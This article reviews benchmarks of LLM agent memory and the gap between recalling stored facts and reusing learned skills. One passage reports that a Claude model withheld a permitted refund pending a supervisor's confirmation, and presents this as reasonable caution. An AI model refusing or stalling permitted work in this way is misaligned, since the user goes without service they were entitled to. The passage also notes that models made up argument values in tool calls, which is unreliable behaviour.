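# Recall versus Skill Reuse in Tests of LLM Agent Memory

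## Four things an agent can carry into a later task

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to continue text. On its own, it answers a prompt and stops. An LLM agent is an LLM working in a loop with tools. It reads an instruction, picks an action (such as a database query, a mouse click or a line of code), sees the result and picks the next action, until it finishes the task or runs out of steps. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its steps and manages what it stores between tasks.

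A model's weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay fixed while the agent works. What the agent learns in one task is therefore unavailable in a later one unless the harness saves it in a memory store, which may hold notes, files, database records or code. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions hundreds of papers on memory in 2025 alone. Many of these papers report that an agent with a store solves more tasks than the same agent without one. That result is hard to interpret because the score rises by the same amount whether the agent looked up a fact it had saved or turned earlier work into a method and applied it to something new.

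Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the working of such an agent as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$. The function $R$ searches the memory store $M_t$ for relevant entries, and the harness puts them into the model's context, the text the model reads before it answers. The model $\pi_\theta$, with its current goals $g_t$, then chooses an action $a_t$. The environment returns feedback $o_t$ and perhaps a success signal $r_t$, and the function $U$ updates the store. In a well-designed system, $U$ not only adds entries but also merges duplicates, settles contradictions and deletes entries. Du points out that because the agent's own decisions determine what goes into the store, one bad entry can do damage for many steps afterwards.

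The equations don't specify what kind of thing $M$ holds or what the model does with it. Recalling a fact and reusing a skill differ in these two ways, and a success rate doesn't measure either.

### A refund today and another next week

In this invented example, an agent handles returns for a shop. On Monday a customer, Ms Okafor, writes that her kettle arrived cracked. The agent looks up her customer number (40718) in the customer database, finds the order, and reads in the returns policy that damaged kitchenware needs a photograph. It asks her for one, attaches it, refunds the full price and sends a confirmation. The next week Ms Okafor writes that the second kettle from the same order is also cracked, and the agent refunds that one too. At least four things could have carried over from the first task to the second.

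The agent may have kept only the customer number and the order number. In that case, it worked out the steps again from the tool descriptions and the policy page, but used the correct numbers from memory. This is value recall, which means finding a stored fact or parameter and giving or using it.

The agent may have kept Monday's trajectory, the full record of that attempt's actions, observations and result, and followed it step by step. This is example reuse, which means solving a new task by imitating a stored solution to a similar one.

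After Monday's case and a few others that week, the agent may have written itself instructions for refunding damaged goods: find the order, look up and follow the requirements for the product's category, refund the full price, and confirm. This is a task-specific procedure, which covers new instances of only one known kind of task.

Or the agent may have learned a more general lesson that isn't specific to kettles or refunds. Before any action that is hard to undo, it should read the current rule for that action and check that the record meets every condition. Afterwards, it should check that the system shows the change. A method like this, learned from experience and useful on kinds of tasks the agent has not seen before, is a transferable skill.

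The second task can show which of the four things an agent carried over only if it differs from the kettle task. Each row of the table keeps the changes to the second task from the rows above it.

| The second task | Customer and order number | Monday's trajectory | Refund procedure | Habit of checking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same customer, same kettle | helps | helps | helps | helps |
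| New customer | fails | helps | helps | helps |
| New product: a mattress, which a carrier must collect first | fails | fails | helps | helps |
| New policy: store credit in place of money | fails | fails | fails | helps |
| Different department: staff travel claims | fails | fails | fails | helps, since travel claims also follow written rules |

The last entry would also fail if the different department were marketing, where the agent writes product descriptions and has no rule to check. A transferable skill applies only to a certain range of tasks, which test designers have to specify.

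"Fails" in the table means that the stored entry no longer helps, though a capable model may still solve the task from scratch. Sometimes the entry does harm, as when the old refund procedure leads the agent to pay out money under a policy that allows only credit. The rows form an orderly progression only because each change is added to the previous ones. If the shop changes its policy but Ms Okafor is still the customer, her stored number is still correct, so a test that varies only the policy can still reward value recall.

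The awkward case is the model that reads Monday's trajectory and works out the general rule on the spot. The store then holds an example while the behaviour looks like a skill. The levels are for this reason best understood as descriptions of what the agent does with an entry, and the file format is weak evidence about that. (Evo-Memory, a benchmark with its own section below, uses a coarser pair of terms, "conversational recall" and "experience reuse"; the second takes in the last three levels here.)

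### Knowing that and knowing how

The distinction is much older than language models. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1946, and again in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), that knowing how to do something differs in kind from knowing that something is true. In his words, "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the example of an instructor who points at a swimmer and correctly tells you that this is a way you could swim too. You can believe the instructor and still not know how to swim.

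His opponents reply that the learner does lack a truth, or lacks it in a practical form. Pavese, one of them, models that practical form on computer programs, which break a task into operations the system can already execute. On her account, a written method is close to know-how for anything that can carry out every line, and an agent with the right tools nearly can.

Psychologists draw a similar distinction between declarative memory, which a person can consult deliberately, and procedural memory, which shows only in what the person does. The best-known evidence comes from H.M., a patient who could no longer form lasting memories of events after brain surgery. Over three days he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, though each day he had no recollection of having done the task before. *Intact Artificial Grammar Learning in Amnesia* (1992) is closer to the problem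 with agents. Thirteen amnesic patients and fourteen control subjects studied letter strings that followed an artificial grammar, then sorted new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical. The patients sorted as well as the controls but were worse at recognising the strings they had studied. Without separate tests of sorting and recognition, the experimenters could not have seen this difference.

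Writers on agents have adopted psychologists' terms for memory. *SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills, treats skills as the agent's procedural memory and cites ACT-R, a theory of cognition in which procedural memory consists of condition–action rules. The term fits only loosely. Human procedural memory forms slowly and without awareness, according to *Behavioral Signatures of Memory Resources for Language*, whereas an agent can write a skill file in one go, anyone can read it, and the model has to reread it for each use. In the cognitive architectures that *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) describes, practice compiles facts into rules. A text note doesn't go through this process, and by the psychologists' criteria it is declarative memory that contains instructions.

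*Neural Procedural Memory* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a "text-action disconnect", in which a model reads a written workflow and then skips steps. Its alternative is to store a skill as a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations. The method computes this vector from the contrast between good and bad behaviour in past attempts and adds it to the activations while the agent works. With the small model Qwen3-8B, the average score over four benchmarks was 30.6 without memory, 36.3 with the vectors, 37.9 with written workflows and 41.9 with both. Adding the vectors improved on text alone, so the disconnect does lower scores, but text alone still did slightly better than vectors alone.

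Even H.M. is a less clear case than the textbooks suggest. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that he received and used verbal instructions at every session, so his skill relied on stated facts each time. For LLM agents, *Memory-Skill Isomorphism* (2026) proposes keeping memory notes in the same file structure as skills, so that the agent opens both in the same way. A folder's label, "memory" or "skills", is therefore weak evidence of which of the four levels is involved.

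### The forms agents have used

Reflexion (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) stores criticism in everyday language. The agent attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and after a failure a model writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The next attempt begins with that reflection in context. The store usually holds one to three reflections. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the agent solved 130 of 134 tasks over twelve rounds of retries.

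Every retry, however, was at the same task in the same room. One of the two ways Shinn and colleagues say the memory helped is that the agent could search a room thoroughly over several attempts. An agent that remembers which drawers hold no spatula has recalled a value. Their best evidence for more than recall comes from questions over Wikipedia text, where reflections added 8 percentage points compared with keeping only the latest trajectory. This was an early raw-trajectory control, in which the same agent gets the stored record instead of what was distilled from it.

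ExpeL carried experience from one task to another. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpeL*, had an agent collect attempts at training tasks. A model then compared failures with successes and kept a list of general lessons, which it could add to, edit, vote up or vote down; a lesson whose count reached zero dropped out. At test time the agent received the whole list plus the most similar successful trajectories. The system thus held examples and lessons side by side, and the experimenters ran it with each alone:

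| Success rate (%) | No memory | Trajectories only | Lessons only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions over Wikipedia) | 28 | 31 | 36 | 39 |
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 40 | 55 | 50 | 59 |

Examples helped more where success depends on exact sequences of actions, and lessons helped more where the agent has to analyse what it reads. ExpeL also includes one of the first attempts at transfer. Lessons from HotpotQA raised the agent's accuracy at checking factual claims in another dataset, FEVER, from 63% to 70%, but GPT-4 had first rewritten the lessons using worked examples from FEVER. Without those examples, accuracy was 65%, with a standard error of 1.7 points, which is weak evidence of transfer.

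*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) stored code for later tasks. Its agent used GPT-4 to play Minecraft by writing small programs, such as one that crafts a stone shovel. When a second copy of the model judged that a program had completed its task, the agent saved the program in a library under a description of what it does. For a new task, the agent retrieved the five most relevant programs and could call them from inside new ones. Storing code avoids part of the text-action disconnect, because running a program carries out the steps written in it.

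*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) went back to storing text. It prompted a model to extract common routines from an agent's successful sessions on websites and to replace each specific value with a slot, so that "dry cat food" became "{product-name}". This design removes value recall, at least where the model follows the prompt. Workflows can also build on one another. After the agent learned to find a place by its name on a map site, it used that routine as the first half of a new one for getting the place's zip code.

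The current form of stored experience is the skill file. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a standard format for skills, called Agent Skills. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes this format as a common container for these different kinds of experience. The central file, SKILL.md, contains instructions on what to do, what to check and which pitfalls to avoid. The agent typically sees only the names and descriptions of its skills at first, and opens the body of a skill when that skill seems relevant.

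*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turned the same trajectories into either a cleaned-up workflow or a skill file, and skills came out 6 points ahead in matched comparisons. Based on labels for a sample of runs, the paper attributed 65.7% of skill cases to "procedural anchoring", meaning that the file kept the agent to a reliable order of steps, and only 4.5% to supplying a missing fact. Results depended heavily on whether the skills came from successful or failed attempts. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, OpenAI's Codex agent solved 59% with no stored experience, 75% with skills distilled from five successful attempts and 52% with skills distilled from five failures. These comparisons concern how to package experience. A later section discusses SkillEvolBench, which examines how far a skill file helps beyond its source tasks.

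### Other reasons for a rising score

When an agent with a memory store keeps improving over a series of tasks, researchers need to rule out five ordinary explanations, using a separate control for each, before they credit the improvement to a skill.

- The model could already do the task. Run the same agent on the same tasks with its store wiped or switched off (a memory-free control).
- The later tasks are near-duplicates of the earlier ones. Test on held-out tasks, which the agent did not meet while building its store, and draw them from different templates.
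- The store contains the answer itself. Change the values in the task so that the old answer is wrong.
- The context got longer, or the agent got more computation. Give the comparison agent as much text, ideally raw trajectories, and as many steps.
- The agent adapted during the test. Let it read the store but not change it (a frozen test).

Voyager shows why the memory-free control comes first. The agent started in a new Minecraft world with an empty inventory and had three attempts at each of four tasks it had not seen. It succeeded in all twelve attempts with its skill library and in eleven without it. The library did make the agent faster, at roughly 18 to 21 rounds of prompting per task compared with 26 to 36 without it. Du's survey attributes a 15.3-fold gain in speed to the library, but in Wang and colleagues' own results that figure compares the whole of Voyager with an earlier agent,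 AutoGPT, on making a first wooden tool. Voyager took 6 rounds, AutoGPT took 92, and Voyager without its library took 7.

Near-duplicates are common because benchmark builders often write one template and fill it in many times. WebArena, the set of 812 website tasks on which Wang and colleagues tested Agent Workflow Memory, was built this way. Their agent solved 35.5% of all the tasks, against 23.5% for the best earlier agent that worked without site-specific human help. To address the near-duplicates, they repeated the comparison with one task per template. Their agent solved 33.2%, against 20.5% for a version of the same rival, so duplicates alone do not explain the gain. But the gain was measured on the same five websites, which makes it good evidence for task-specific procedures and weak evidence for anything wider. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory mechanisms, warns that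 an agent may save a benchmark-specific shortcut as if it were a general skill, and recommends measuring transfer instead of repeated success on near-duplicates.

On length of context, ExpeL supplies a neat check. When Zhao and colleagues gave the agent randomly chosen successful trajectories in place of similar ones, success on ALFWorld fell from 59% to 42.5%, barely above the 40% of the agent with no memory. Extra text as such was worth almost nothing. (This leaves imitation fully in play, since similar trajectories are the ones worth imitating.)

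Extra computation is harder to dismiss as an explanation for gains. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a critical review of how researchers evaluate skills, discusses a study of web agents by Hajimiri and colleagues. In that study, gains from added experience could disappear once the plain agent got 15 steps instead of 10 and a trimmed view of the page. Zhang reasonably adds that someone deciding whether to switch on a memory module doesn't need to correct for its extra computation, because that computation comes with the module. The equal-budget comparison is for choosing between setups when the total budget is capped.

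Adaptation during the test can be mistaken for generalisation. Agent Workflow Memory has an offline mode, where the agent extracts workflows from training examples and uses that fixed set throughout the test, and an online mode, where it keeps extracting workflows from the test tasks. The reported advantage of 8.9 to 14 points on unfamiliar tasks, websites and domains comes from the online mode, so the agent had extracted some of its workflows for a new domain from earlier test tasks in that domain. This ability is useful, but it differs from starting the test with a skill that already works.

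A common shortcut, which defeats the purpose of the memory-free control, is to estimate a skill's effect by comparing tasks on which the agent opened a skill with tasks on which it did not. The agent chose when to open a skill, so the two groups of tasks may differ in difficulty. Zhang cites a study by Cho and Park in which this comparison favoured skills, even though runs with skills disabled did better on the same tasks where the agent had retrieved one.

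## Questions about a long history (LongMemEval and MemoryAgentBench)

The standard test of agent memory measures almost only value recall. The tester feeds a system a long record of past conversations, one session at a time, and then asks questions whose answers are in that record. A second model, the judge, marks each reply right or wrong against an answer key.

LoCoMo is an early example. To build it, Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, had pairs of LLM agents, each given a persona and a timeline of life events, write long conversations, which human annotators then corrected. A conversation averages 600 turns and 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), over as many as 32 sessions. The version in recent use has ten conversations and 1,986 questions. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) and *ContextFact* (2026) drop the trick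 questions and report on the remaining 1,540, of which 841 ask for a single fact. A current model can read a whole 16,000-token conversation, so a good score doesn't require a memory store.

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses longer histories and more varied questions. Its 500 questions test five abilities: extracting a detail, reasoning across sessions, reasoning about time, keeping up with changed facts, and abstaining when the history doesn't contain the answer.

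| Question type | Questions | What a correct reply requires |
|---|---|---|
| One session, user | 70 | A detail the user mentioned |
| One session, assistant | 56 | A detail the assistant supplied |
| One session, preference | 30 | A suggestion that fits what the user likes |
| Several sessions | 133 | Details combined from two or more chats |
| Time | 133 | Dates, durations or the order of events |
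| Updated facts | 78 | The latest value of something that changed |

Thirty of the 500 contain a false premise, and the correct reply is that the user never mentioned the thing in question.

Each question comes with its own history. The shorter version has about 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens, and the longer one has 500 sessions and 1.5 million tokens. At most six sessions contain evidence for the answer. The rest are filler, half simulated chats and half drawn from two public collections.

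### One question from storage to score

*Drawing on Memory* (Stern and Nadel, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks what first went wrong with a car after its March service. The dates and faults that follow are invented, but the procedure is the one LongMemEval uses.

The benchmark's builders write the question, the answer (the satnav failed) and the evidence: a service on 15 March, a dead satnav on 22 March and a burst tyre in April. A model playing the user mentions each fact in passing during a chat about something else. It might bring up the satnav while asking how warranty claims work. Annotators check and edit these chats, and a program scatters them among the filler sessions.

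The system under test now reads the sessions in order. Stern and Nadel's agent rates each session from 0 to 6 for how relevant, specific and explicit its personal facts are, and stores nothing from those that score below 3. For each of the others, it writes a fact entry alongside a short imagined scene containing the same facts. When the question arrives in a new session, the agent searches its store, finds the three car entries, puts them in date order and replies. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, receives the question, the key and the reply, and answers yes or no.

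On 99 questions, the agent got 73.7% right with the scenes and 53.5% with fact entries alone. The scenes added 40 points on questions about time and nothing on questions about a single session. With only twenty questions of each type, 40 points is eight questions. Still, the pattern suggests that the agent had trouble combining several dated facts rather than finding a single one.

### What the judge accepts

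Maharana and colleagues originally scored LoCoMo without a judge, using F1, which combines the share of the reply's words that appear in the key with the share of the key's words that appear in the reply. A correct but wordy reply scores badly. The choice of measure can change which system ranks higher. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for the same systems. A model judge marked 42% of answers right for a plain embedding search (which finds text by similarity of meaning) and 34% for a system called MemoryBank, but MemoryBank had the higher F1, at 0.29 compared with 0.15 for the search.

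LongMemEval instructs its judge to accept an answer that is off by one when counting days, and to accept a reply that includes an outdated value as long as it gives the new one as the answer. Wu and colleagues checked the judge against human experts on 420 replies, and the two agreed on more than 97%. Agreement fell to 90% in the worst cases, which involved preferences and abstention. Replies to those questions are more open-ended. The judge is therefore a minor source of error for questions about plain facts.

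### Old scores and current ones

On LongMemEval, GPT-4o answered 87% of the questions correctly when given only the evidence sessions and 61% when given the whole 115,000-token history. ChatGPT's memory feature did worse than GPT-4o with the chats in its context, even on short histories of three to six sessions, scoring 58% against 92% on a sample of 97 questions. ChatGPT usually recorded the evidence but then altered it while compressing its notes. These results are from 2024, and the models tested are now far behind current ones.

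Researchers still use both tests in late 2026, as *ContextFact* did in November, but differences in method between papers make it hard to name a best score. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) uses the smaller GPT-4o-mini as its judge and averages three runs. The model that writes the answers also varies. In *CMI-Mem*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) even train their memory manager on LongMemEval. The shorter version of LongMemEval no longer tests storage when a system can read it whole, and even GPT-5.2, which is no longer current, has a context window of about 400,000 tokens. A high score on that version reveals little about the memory store unless it is reported with the score the same model gets by reading the full history.

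### What the question gives away

*Mem2ActBench* (2026) describes LoCoMo, LongMemEval and similar benchmarks as following a pattern of question, retrieval and answer, in which the test supplies the query. In the refund example, Ms Okafor writes only that her kettle is cracked. The agent has to realise that a refund needs a customer number and that it may have one stored, then find the number and put it in the right field of the refund tool. If the test instead asks "What is Ms Okafor's customer number?", the agent doesn't have to realise either of those things, and the test ends before the agent has to fill in the field.

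*CMI-Mem* raises a related problem. Judging a memory store by a sample of questions makes any entry they don't touch look worthless, but in real use an agent often has to recall an entry from a cue in the situation, without a precise question. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) objects that benchmarks like LoCoMo never check whether what the agent retained makes it better at later tasks. LongMemEval's preference questions come closest to this, since a good reply applies a stored fact to a new request, but there are only 30 of them. MemoryArena and MERIT, covered later, do make the agent act on what it remembers.

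Recall tests can also favour the wrong design for skill learning. When Wu and colleagues replaced the raw conversation with extracted facts or summaries, accuracy fell on every type of question except those spanning several sessions. An agent that condenses ten refunds into one procedure discards the kind of detail needed to answer these questions. Tuning a memory store for LongMemEval could therefore make it worse at producing anything reusable, though nobody has shown this directly with these tests.

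### Is "test-time learning" a skill?

MemoryAgentBench is meant to test more than recall. In *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025) split long texts into chunks, gave each system the chunks one at a time with an instruction to memorise them, and then asked questions. They sort the tasks into accurate retrieval, which includes a reworked LongMemEval, test-time learning, long-range understanding and selective forgetting. They define test-time learning as the ability to take on new behaviours or skills during deployment, without further training, which sounds like what a test of skill reuse should measure.

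The tasks are narrower than the definition. Five of the six are sentence classification tasks, in which the agent reads about 103,000 tokens of labelled sentences, such as bank customers' messages sorted into 77 kinds of request, and then labels new sentences. In the sixth, the agent reads 1.4 million tokens of conversations about films and recommends twenty films.

| Score (%) | Accurate retrieval | Classification | Film recommendation |
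|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reading directly | 59.7 | 89.4 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, reading directly | 71.8 | 75.6 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, reading directly | 49.2 | 82.0 | 15.1 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 60.5 | 75.4 | 13.6 |
| HippoRAG-v2, search over a graph | 65.1 | 61.4 | 10.2 |
| MemGPT, agent-managed store | 34.3 | 67.6 | 14.0 |
| Mem0, extracted facts | 32.6 | 32.4 | 10.0 |

The last four systems all run on GPT-4o-mini, so its row is their baseline. (A model "reading directly" keeps the most recent text that fits in its context.) Good search helps a lot with retrieval and hurts with classification. Hu and colleagues say that most retrieval systems beat GPT-4o-mini on accurate retrieval, but only five of their twelve do when scores are averaged over the four retrieval tasks. None of the twelve beats it on test-time learning. The contrast between the two columns is more interesting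 than the absolute scores, which are out of date because the models are old.

The number of labelled examples the model receives could explain that contrast about as well as a difference between recall and skill. Keyword search only matches words and does not learn, yet GPT-4o-mini still labels 75% of sentences correctly with it, compared with 82% when it reads everything. The search returns ten chunks of 4,096 tokens, or about 40,000 tokens, so the model sees roughly two-fifths of the labelled examples. Having fewer examples to imitate could account for the whole gap. Mem0's poor result probably has a similar cause, because a system designed to extract facts has no obvious fact to keep from a labelled sentence.

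These tasks need many stored examples, and example reuse is enough to do well on them. A model that reads a hundred thousand tokens of labelled sentences may also learn the boundaries between categories, but that is at most a task-specific procedure, since every new sentence belongs to a category it has already seen. One could test for such learning by having the agent write a rule for each category, deleting the examples and testing it again. The film task is harder to interpret. All the systems score between 9% and 18%, models know a good deal about films from their training, and the main results include no memory-free control to show how much the conversations helped.

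### Questions about the agent's own past

Two benchmarks from 2026 replace the user's chats with trajectories, which brings the questions closer to skills. For *LongMemEval-V2*, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 1,540 attempts by web agents at tasks on shopping sites, a forum and the office platform ServiceNow. About half the attempts succeeded. They used these attempts to write 451 questions on what an experienced colleague would know: how pages look, what an action changes, the steps of common jobs, recurring pitfalls, and which assumptions from elsewhere are false in these environments. The history for each question is 100 trajectories (25 million tokens) or about 500 (115 million), far too much for a model to read whole. The best model they tested without any history answered 14% of the questions correctly, so prior knowledge explains little of a high score.

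The memory system takes in the trajectories and returns up to 200,000 tokens of evidence. A fixed small model, Qwen3.5-9B, then writes the answer from that evidence. This isolates the quality of the memory. The best system, which averaged 72.5%, stores raw trajectories as files and has a coding agent search them with the help of extra instructions and scripts. OpenAI's Codex agent, given the same files without those instructions and scripts, reached 69.3%.

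Adding distilled notes to an ordinary search over raw records helped especially with questions about workflows. Accuracy on those questions rose from 41.5% to 52.8% with the smaller history and from 29.3% to 43.4% with the larger, while accuracy on questions about how pages look rose only about 5 points. This is decent evidence that notes make a procedure easier to find and state.

The test only requires the model to state the procedure. For a workflow question about ordering a laptop, the small model has to produce the right steps, but it never opens the website. An agent placing the order has to recognise that the workflow applies, find each button on the current page, fill in today's values, notice when the form rejects one, and recover. The work on the text-action disconnect found that models sometimes skip steps of a workflow they have just read, so a model that answers correctly may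 still fail to carry out the task. An agent also doesn't need to be able to describe a procedure to perform it, since Voyager's agent could run a stored program whether or not it could have described the steps. The questions in LongMemEval-V2 need 1.4 trajectories on average, so a single past attempt usually contains the answer, and the model can look up the procedure like any other fact.

The pitfall questions most resemble real work. An inexperienced colleague sends a screenshot and a message about something that has gone wrong, and the system must supply the lesson. These questions are also the hardest. Even when Wu and colleagues gave Codex only the trajectories that contained the answers, it got 52% of the pitfall questions right, compared with 99% of those about page layout.

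Each question in AMA-Bench is about a single attempt. The main part has 2,496 questions, twelve per trajectory, on work such as web browsing, database queries and software engineering. The questions cover what happened and when, which action made another possible, how a state changed, and how to summarize a long stretch of activity. GPT-5.2 got 72% right. The smaller Qwen3-32B got 52% by simply reading the trajectory, which was better than it did with any earlier memory system. It got 57% with Zhao and colleagues' own system.

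They also supply the best evidence against separating answering questions from doing tasks too sharply. They connected six memory systems to the same agent and measured both its answers and its success at tasks, in a text game (TextWorld) and in database work (Spider2). Across the six systems, the two measures correlated at 0.96 and 0.98, which favours using the much cheaper question test to choose a memory system.

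The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, though. In the text game, two systems did well on both measures, while the other four had almost identical question scores, between 11.6% and 13.9%, but success rates ranging from 27.5% to 37.5%. In the database work, question accuracy fell by 44 points from the best system to the worst, but task success fell by fewer than 11. The benchmark also covers memory only within one episode, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. The agent has to remember what it did earlier in its current task, and it has no previous task from which to bring a skill.

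## Remembered values used in actions (MERIT and Mem2ActBench)

To refund Ms Okafor's second kettle, the agent has to make a tool call, which means writing the name of a function the harness can run and a value for each argument, roughly refund(customer, order, amount). Her message contains none of these three values, so the agent must notice that they are missing, find them and put each in the right field. LoCoMo and LongMemEval test only the second step, finding the values.

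MERIT and Mem2ActBench, two benchmarks from 2026, cover the whole sequence from remembering a value to using it in an action. Both still test value recall, because the agent carries over a value, but the score depends on what the agent does with it.

### A flight budget mentioned earlier

*Mem2ActBench*, from January 2026, works backwards from the tool call to the request. It turns two public collections of tool-use data into conversations and mixes in ordinary chats as interruptions. A model extracts the facts that users stated, groups them by topic, puts them in order and drops any that contradict the rest.

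In one item, the user mentions a budget of $500 in the first turn. A model picks a tool that suits the stored facts and fills in its arguments, here price=500. A second model, told to leave out the value, writes the request that should lead to this call: "Find a flight that fits the budget I mentioned earlier." To pass, the agent has to supply the 500.

Two filters remove requests that reveal the value. The first is a set of rules that reject a request if it contains the value or an identifying part of it, such as the last four digits of an account number. The second gives a model the request and the tool's description but no history, and rejects the request if the model can still fill in the arguments. For example, it rejects a request for somewhere that serves pasta and pizza, because the cuisine is easy to guess as Italian. The final set has 400 requests over 2,029 sessions. Human experts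 examined 200 of the requests and judged that 91.3% of those needed memory.

Seven memory systems took the test, each running on Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. The main score is F1, computed here over argument values instead of words. With the largest model, the best system (A-Mem) scored 35.9, plain retrieval scored 35.3 and the weakest system 22.4, even though the test told them all which tool to use. The more interesting experiment varied only what the model received from memory:

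| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 |
| Five entries from the best search method | 30.7 |
| Exactly the right entries | 53.8 |

*Mem2ActBench* concludes that finding the evidence is the main bottleneck, because perfect search raised the score by 23 points (the difference between the last two rows). But even when given the right entries, the model fell 46 points short of a perfect score, twice that gain, so the same numbers could mean that using the evidence is the larger bottleneck.

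Some of those 46 points have little to do with memory. Accuracy was lowest on arguments that the user had never specified. The tool's default was correct for these, but models often made up a plausible value instead. Models also garbled long values, such as web addresses, when copying them. But the category of errors in which the model didn't use evidence that the system had retrieved grew as the memory systems got better. Failed retrieval remained the largest category, even for the strong systems.

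The F1 score in the first row may include credit for guessed arguments, because a request passes the second filter as long as the model without memory can't reconstruct the whole call. The experiments also used only the 429 sessions that held the evidence, which makes the search easier than it would be in the full collection. The benchmark compares each call with an answer key without running it, so the agent never sees an error message that might prompt it to check its memory again.

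### Tasks that fail without the earlier fact

MERIT (Memory Evaluation for Realistic Instrumented Tasks) has the agent act in a simulated environment, and a program checks the result. Its tasks are linked series of episodes with scripted users, set in three invented domains. Tasks in two of the domains depend on a single remembered fact, while those in the third require several at once. In one series, a user negotiates a refund and later renegotiates the amount, and the agent must eventually pay the current amount.

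MERIT's most useful feature is an automated leak check, which verifies that a later task is impossible without the fact from the earlier episode. An agent with no memory should then score zero, and it did after two repairs to the benchmark. In early runs, agents that acted too early put the fact into the environment before the test episode began. An agent that issued a refund too soon, for instance, would have left the account in the correct final state for the next agent. MERIT therefore scores only what changes during the test episode. Two tasks could also share a correct value, so that one revealed the answer to the other, and the designers made every value unique within its series. MERIT recommends routinely checking the environment for leaks, which cannot occur this way in benchmarks that only ask questions.

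The difficulty rises in steps, and at the hardest level the fact has changed since the agent first learned it. The designers ran 23,440 episodes on GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, at a total cost of $42.57. Memory raised success on dependent tasks from 0.00 to between 0.55 and 1.00. Updated facts gave a wider spread. Each cell below shows the lowest and highest success rate among the three models:

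| Memory, updated facts | First domain | Second domain | Third domain (several facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding retrieval | 0.70–0.90 | 0.38–0.95 | 0.30–0.60 |
| Summary, rewritten after each episode | 0.98–1.00 | 0.80–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Structured fact store | 0.93–1.00 | 0.90–1.00 | 0.70–0.90 |
| Whole history in context | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Embedding retrieval adds new entries without replacing old ones, so after a renegotiation the store holds both amounts, and a search returns both without marking which is current. The other two stores resolve the conflict when they write. Embedding retrieval's scores also varied widely between runs. Three runs of GPT-4.1-mini in the first domain, differing only in random seed, scored 0.45, 0.90 and 0.75, so a paper that ran the test once could have reported any of these. The type of question that caused trouble also differed by model. Haiku 4.5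 was nearly perfect on single facts but scored 0.30 when it had to combine several.

These are facts that go out of date. Procedures do too, and a later section deals with those.

### Retrieved but not used

MERIT separates finding a value from using it by looking inside each episode. Take the memory-dependent episodes in which every needed value was present in the text that the store supplied, and call their number $P$. Let $U$ be the number of these in which the agent acted on the values. Then

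$$\text{share used} = \frac{U}{P}, \qquad \text{Ignore Rate} = 1 - \frac{U}{P}$$

The benchmark's Memory Utilization Rate also measures use, with a program that searches for the stored value as a string. This method is crude because it can miss a value that the agent reformatted before using. The program's results agreed with a single human annotator's at a kappa of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

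When a fact had been updated, agents that retrieved the correct value acted on it only 55% of the time. In the transcripts, some agents averaged the old and new amounts, asked the user, or picked the old amount. When a task needed several facts, agents tended to use those closest to the wording of the request and leave out the rest.

This has an awkward consequence for any test that infers recall from success. Let $r$ be the chance that the value reaches the model, $u$ the chance that the model then uses it correctly, and $g$ the chance of success without it. The success rate is

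$$s = ru + (1-r)g$$

MERIT's leak check keeps $g$ near zero, so $s \approx ru$. With $u$ at 0.55, a store that finds the value every time scores 55%. A store that finds it only 60% of the time, but presents it so clearly that the model always uses it, scores 60% and appears to be the better memory. A low score is therefore poor evidence that the agent forgot. A high score is good evidence that it remembered, but only if a check has shown that $g$ is small.

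$u$ depends on how the store presents a value as well as on the model that reads it, so 55% is not a constant of language models. When the same three models had the whole history in context, including the old amounts, they succeeded every time on updated facts. The history shows the order of events, which a handful of retrieved snippets may not.

Too much retrieved text can also interfere with a task. In *Harness the Memory*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how many entries several memory stores returned. More entries helped models answer questions about long conversations but hurt them in the household tasks of ALFWorld. When the researchers probed one model's attention, they found that it shifted from the task towards the retrieved text as that text grew longer. The answer to a question is in that text, but an agent doing a household task also has to attend to its surroundings.

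Failure to act can even be sensible. MERIT tested Claude Opus 4.8 on updated refunds with the full history in context, and it succeeded only 75% of the time. In the failed episodes, the model quoted the right amount but declined to pay it without a supervisor's confirmation, because the only evidence for the new figure was the user's own word. Many shops would welcome this caution, but the benchmark counts these episodes as failures. Claude Sonnet 5, tested in the same way, did not refuse such payments. It scored 1.00 with the full history, 0.75 with embedding retrieval and 1.00 with the fact store, so the weakness of retrieval on changed facts is not limited to the older models.

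### Corrupted records and the price of memory

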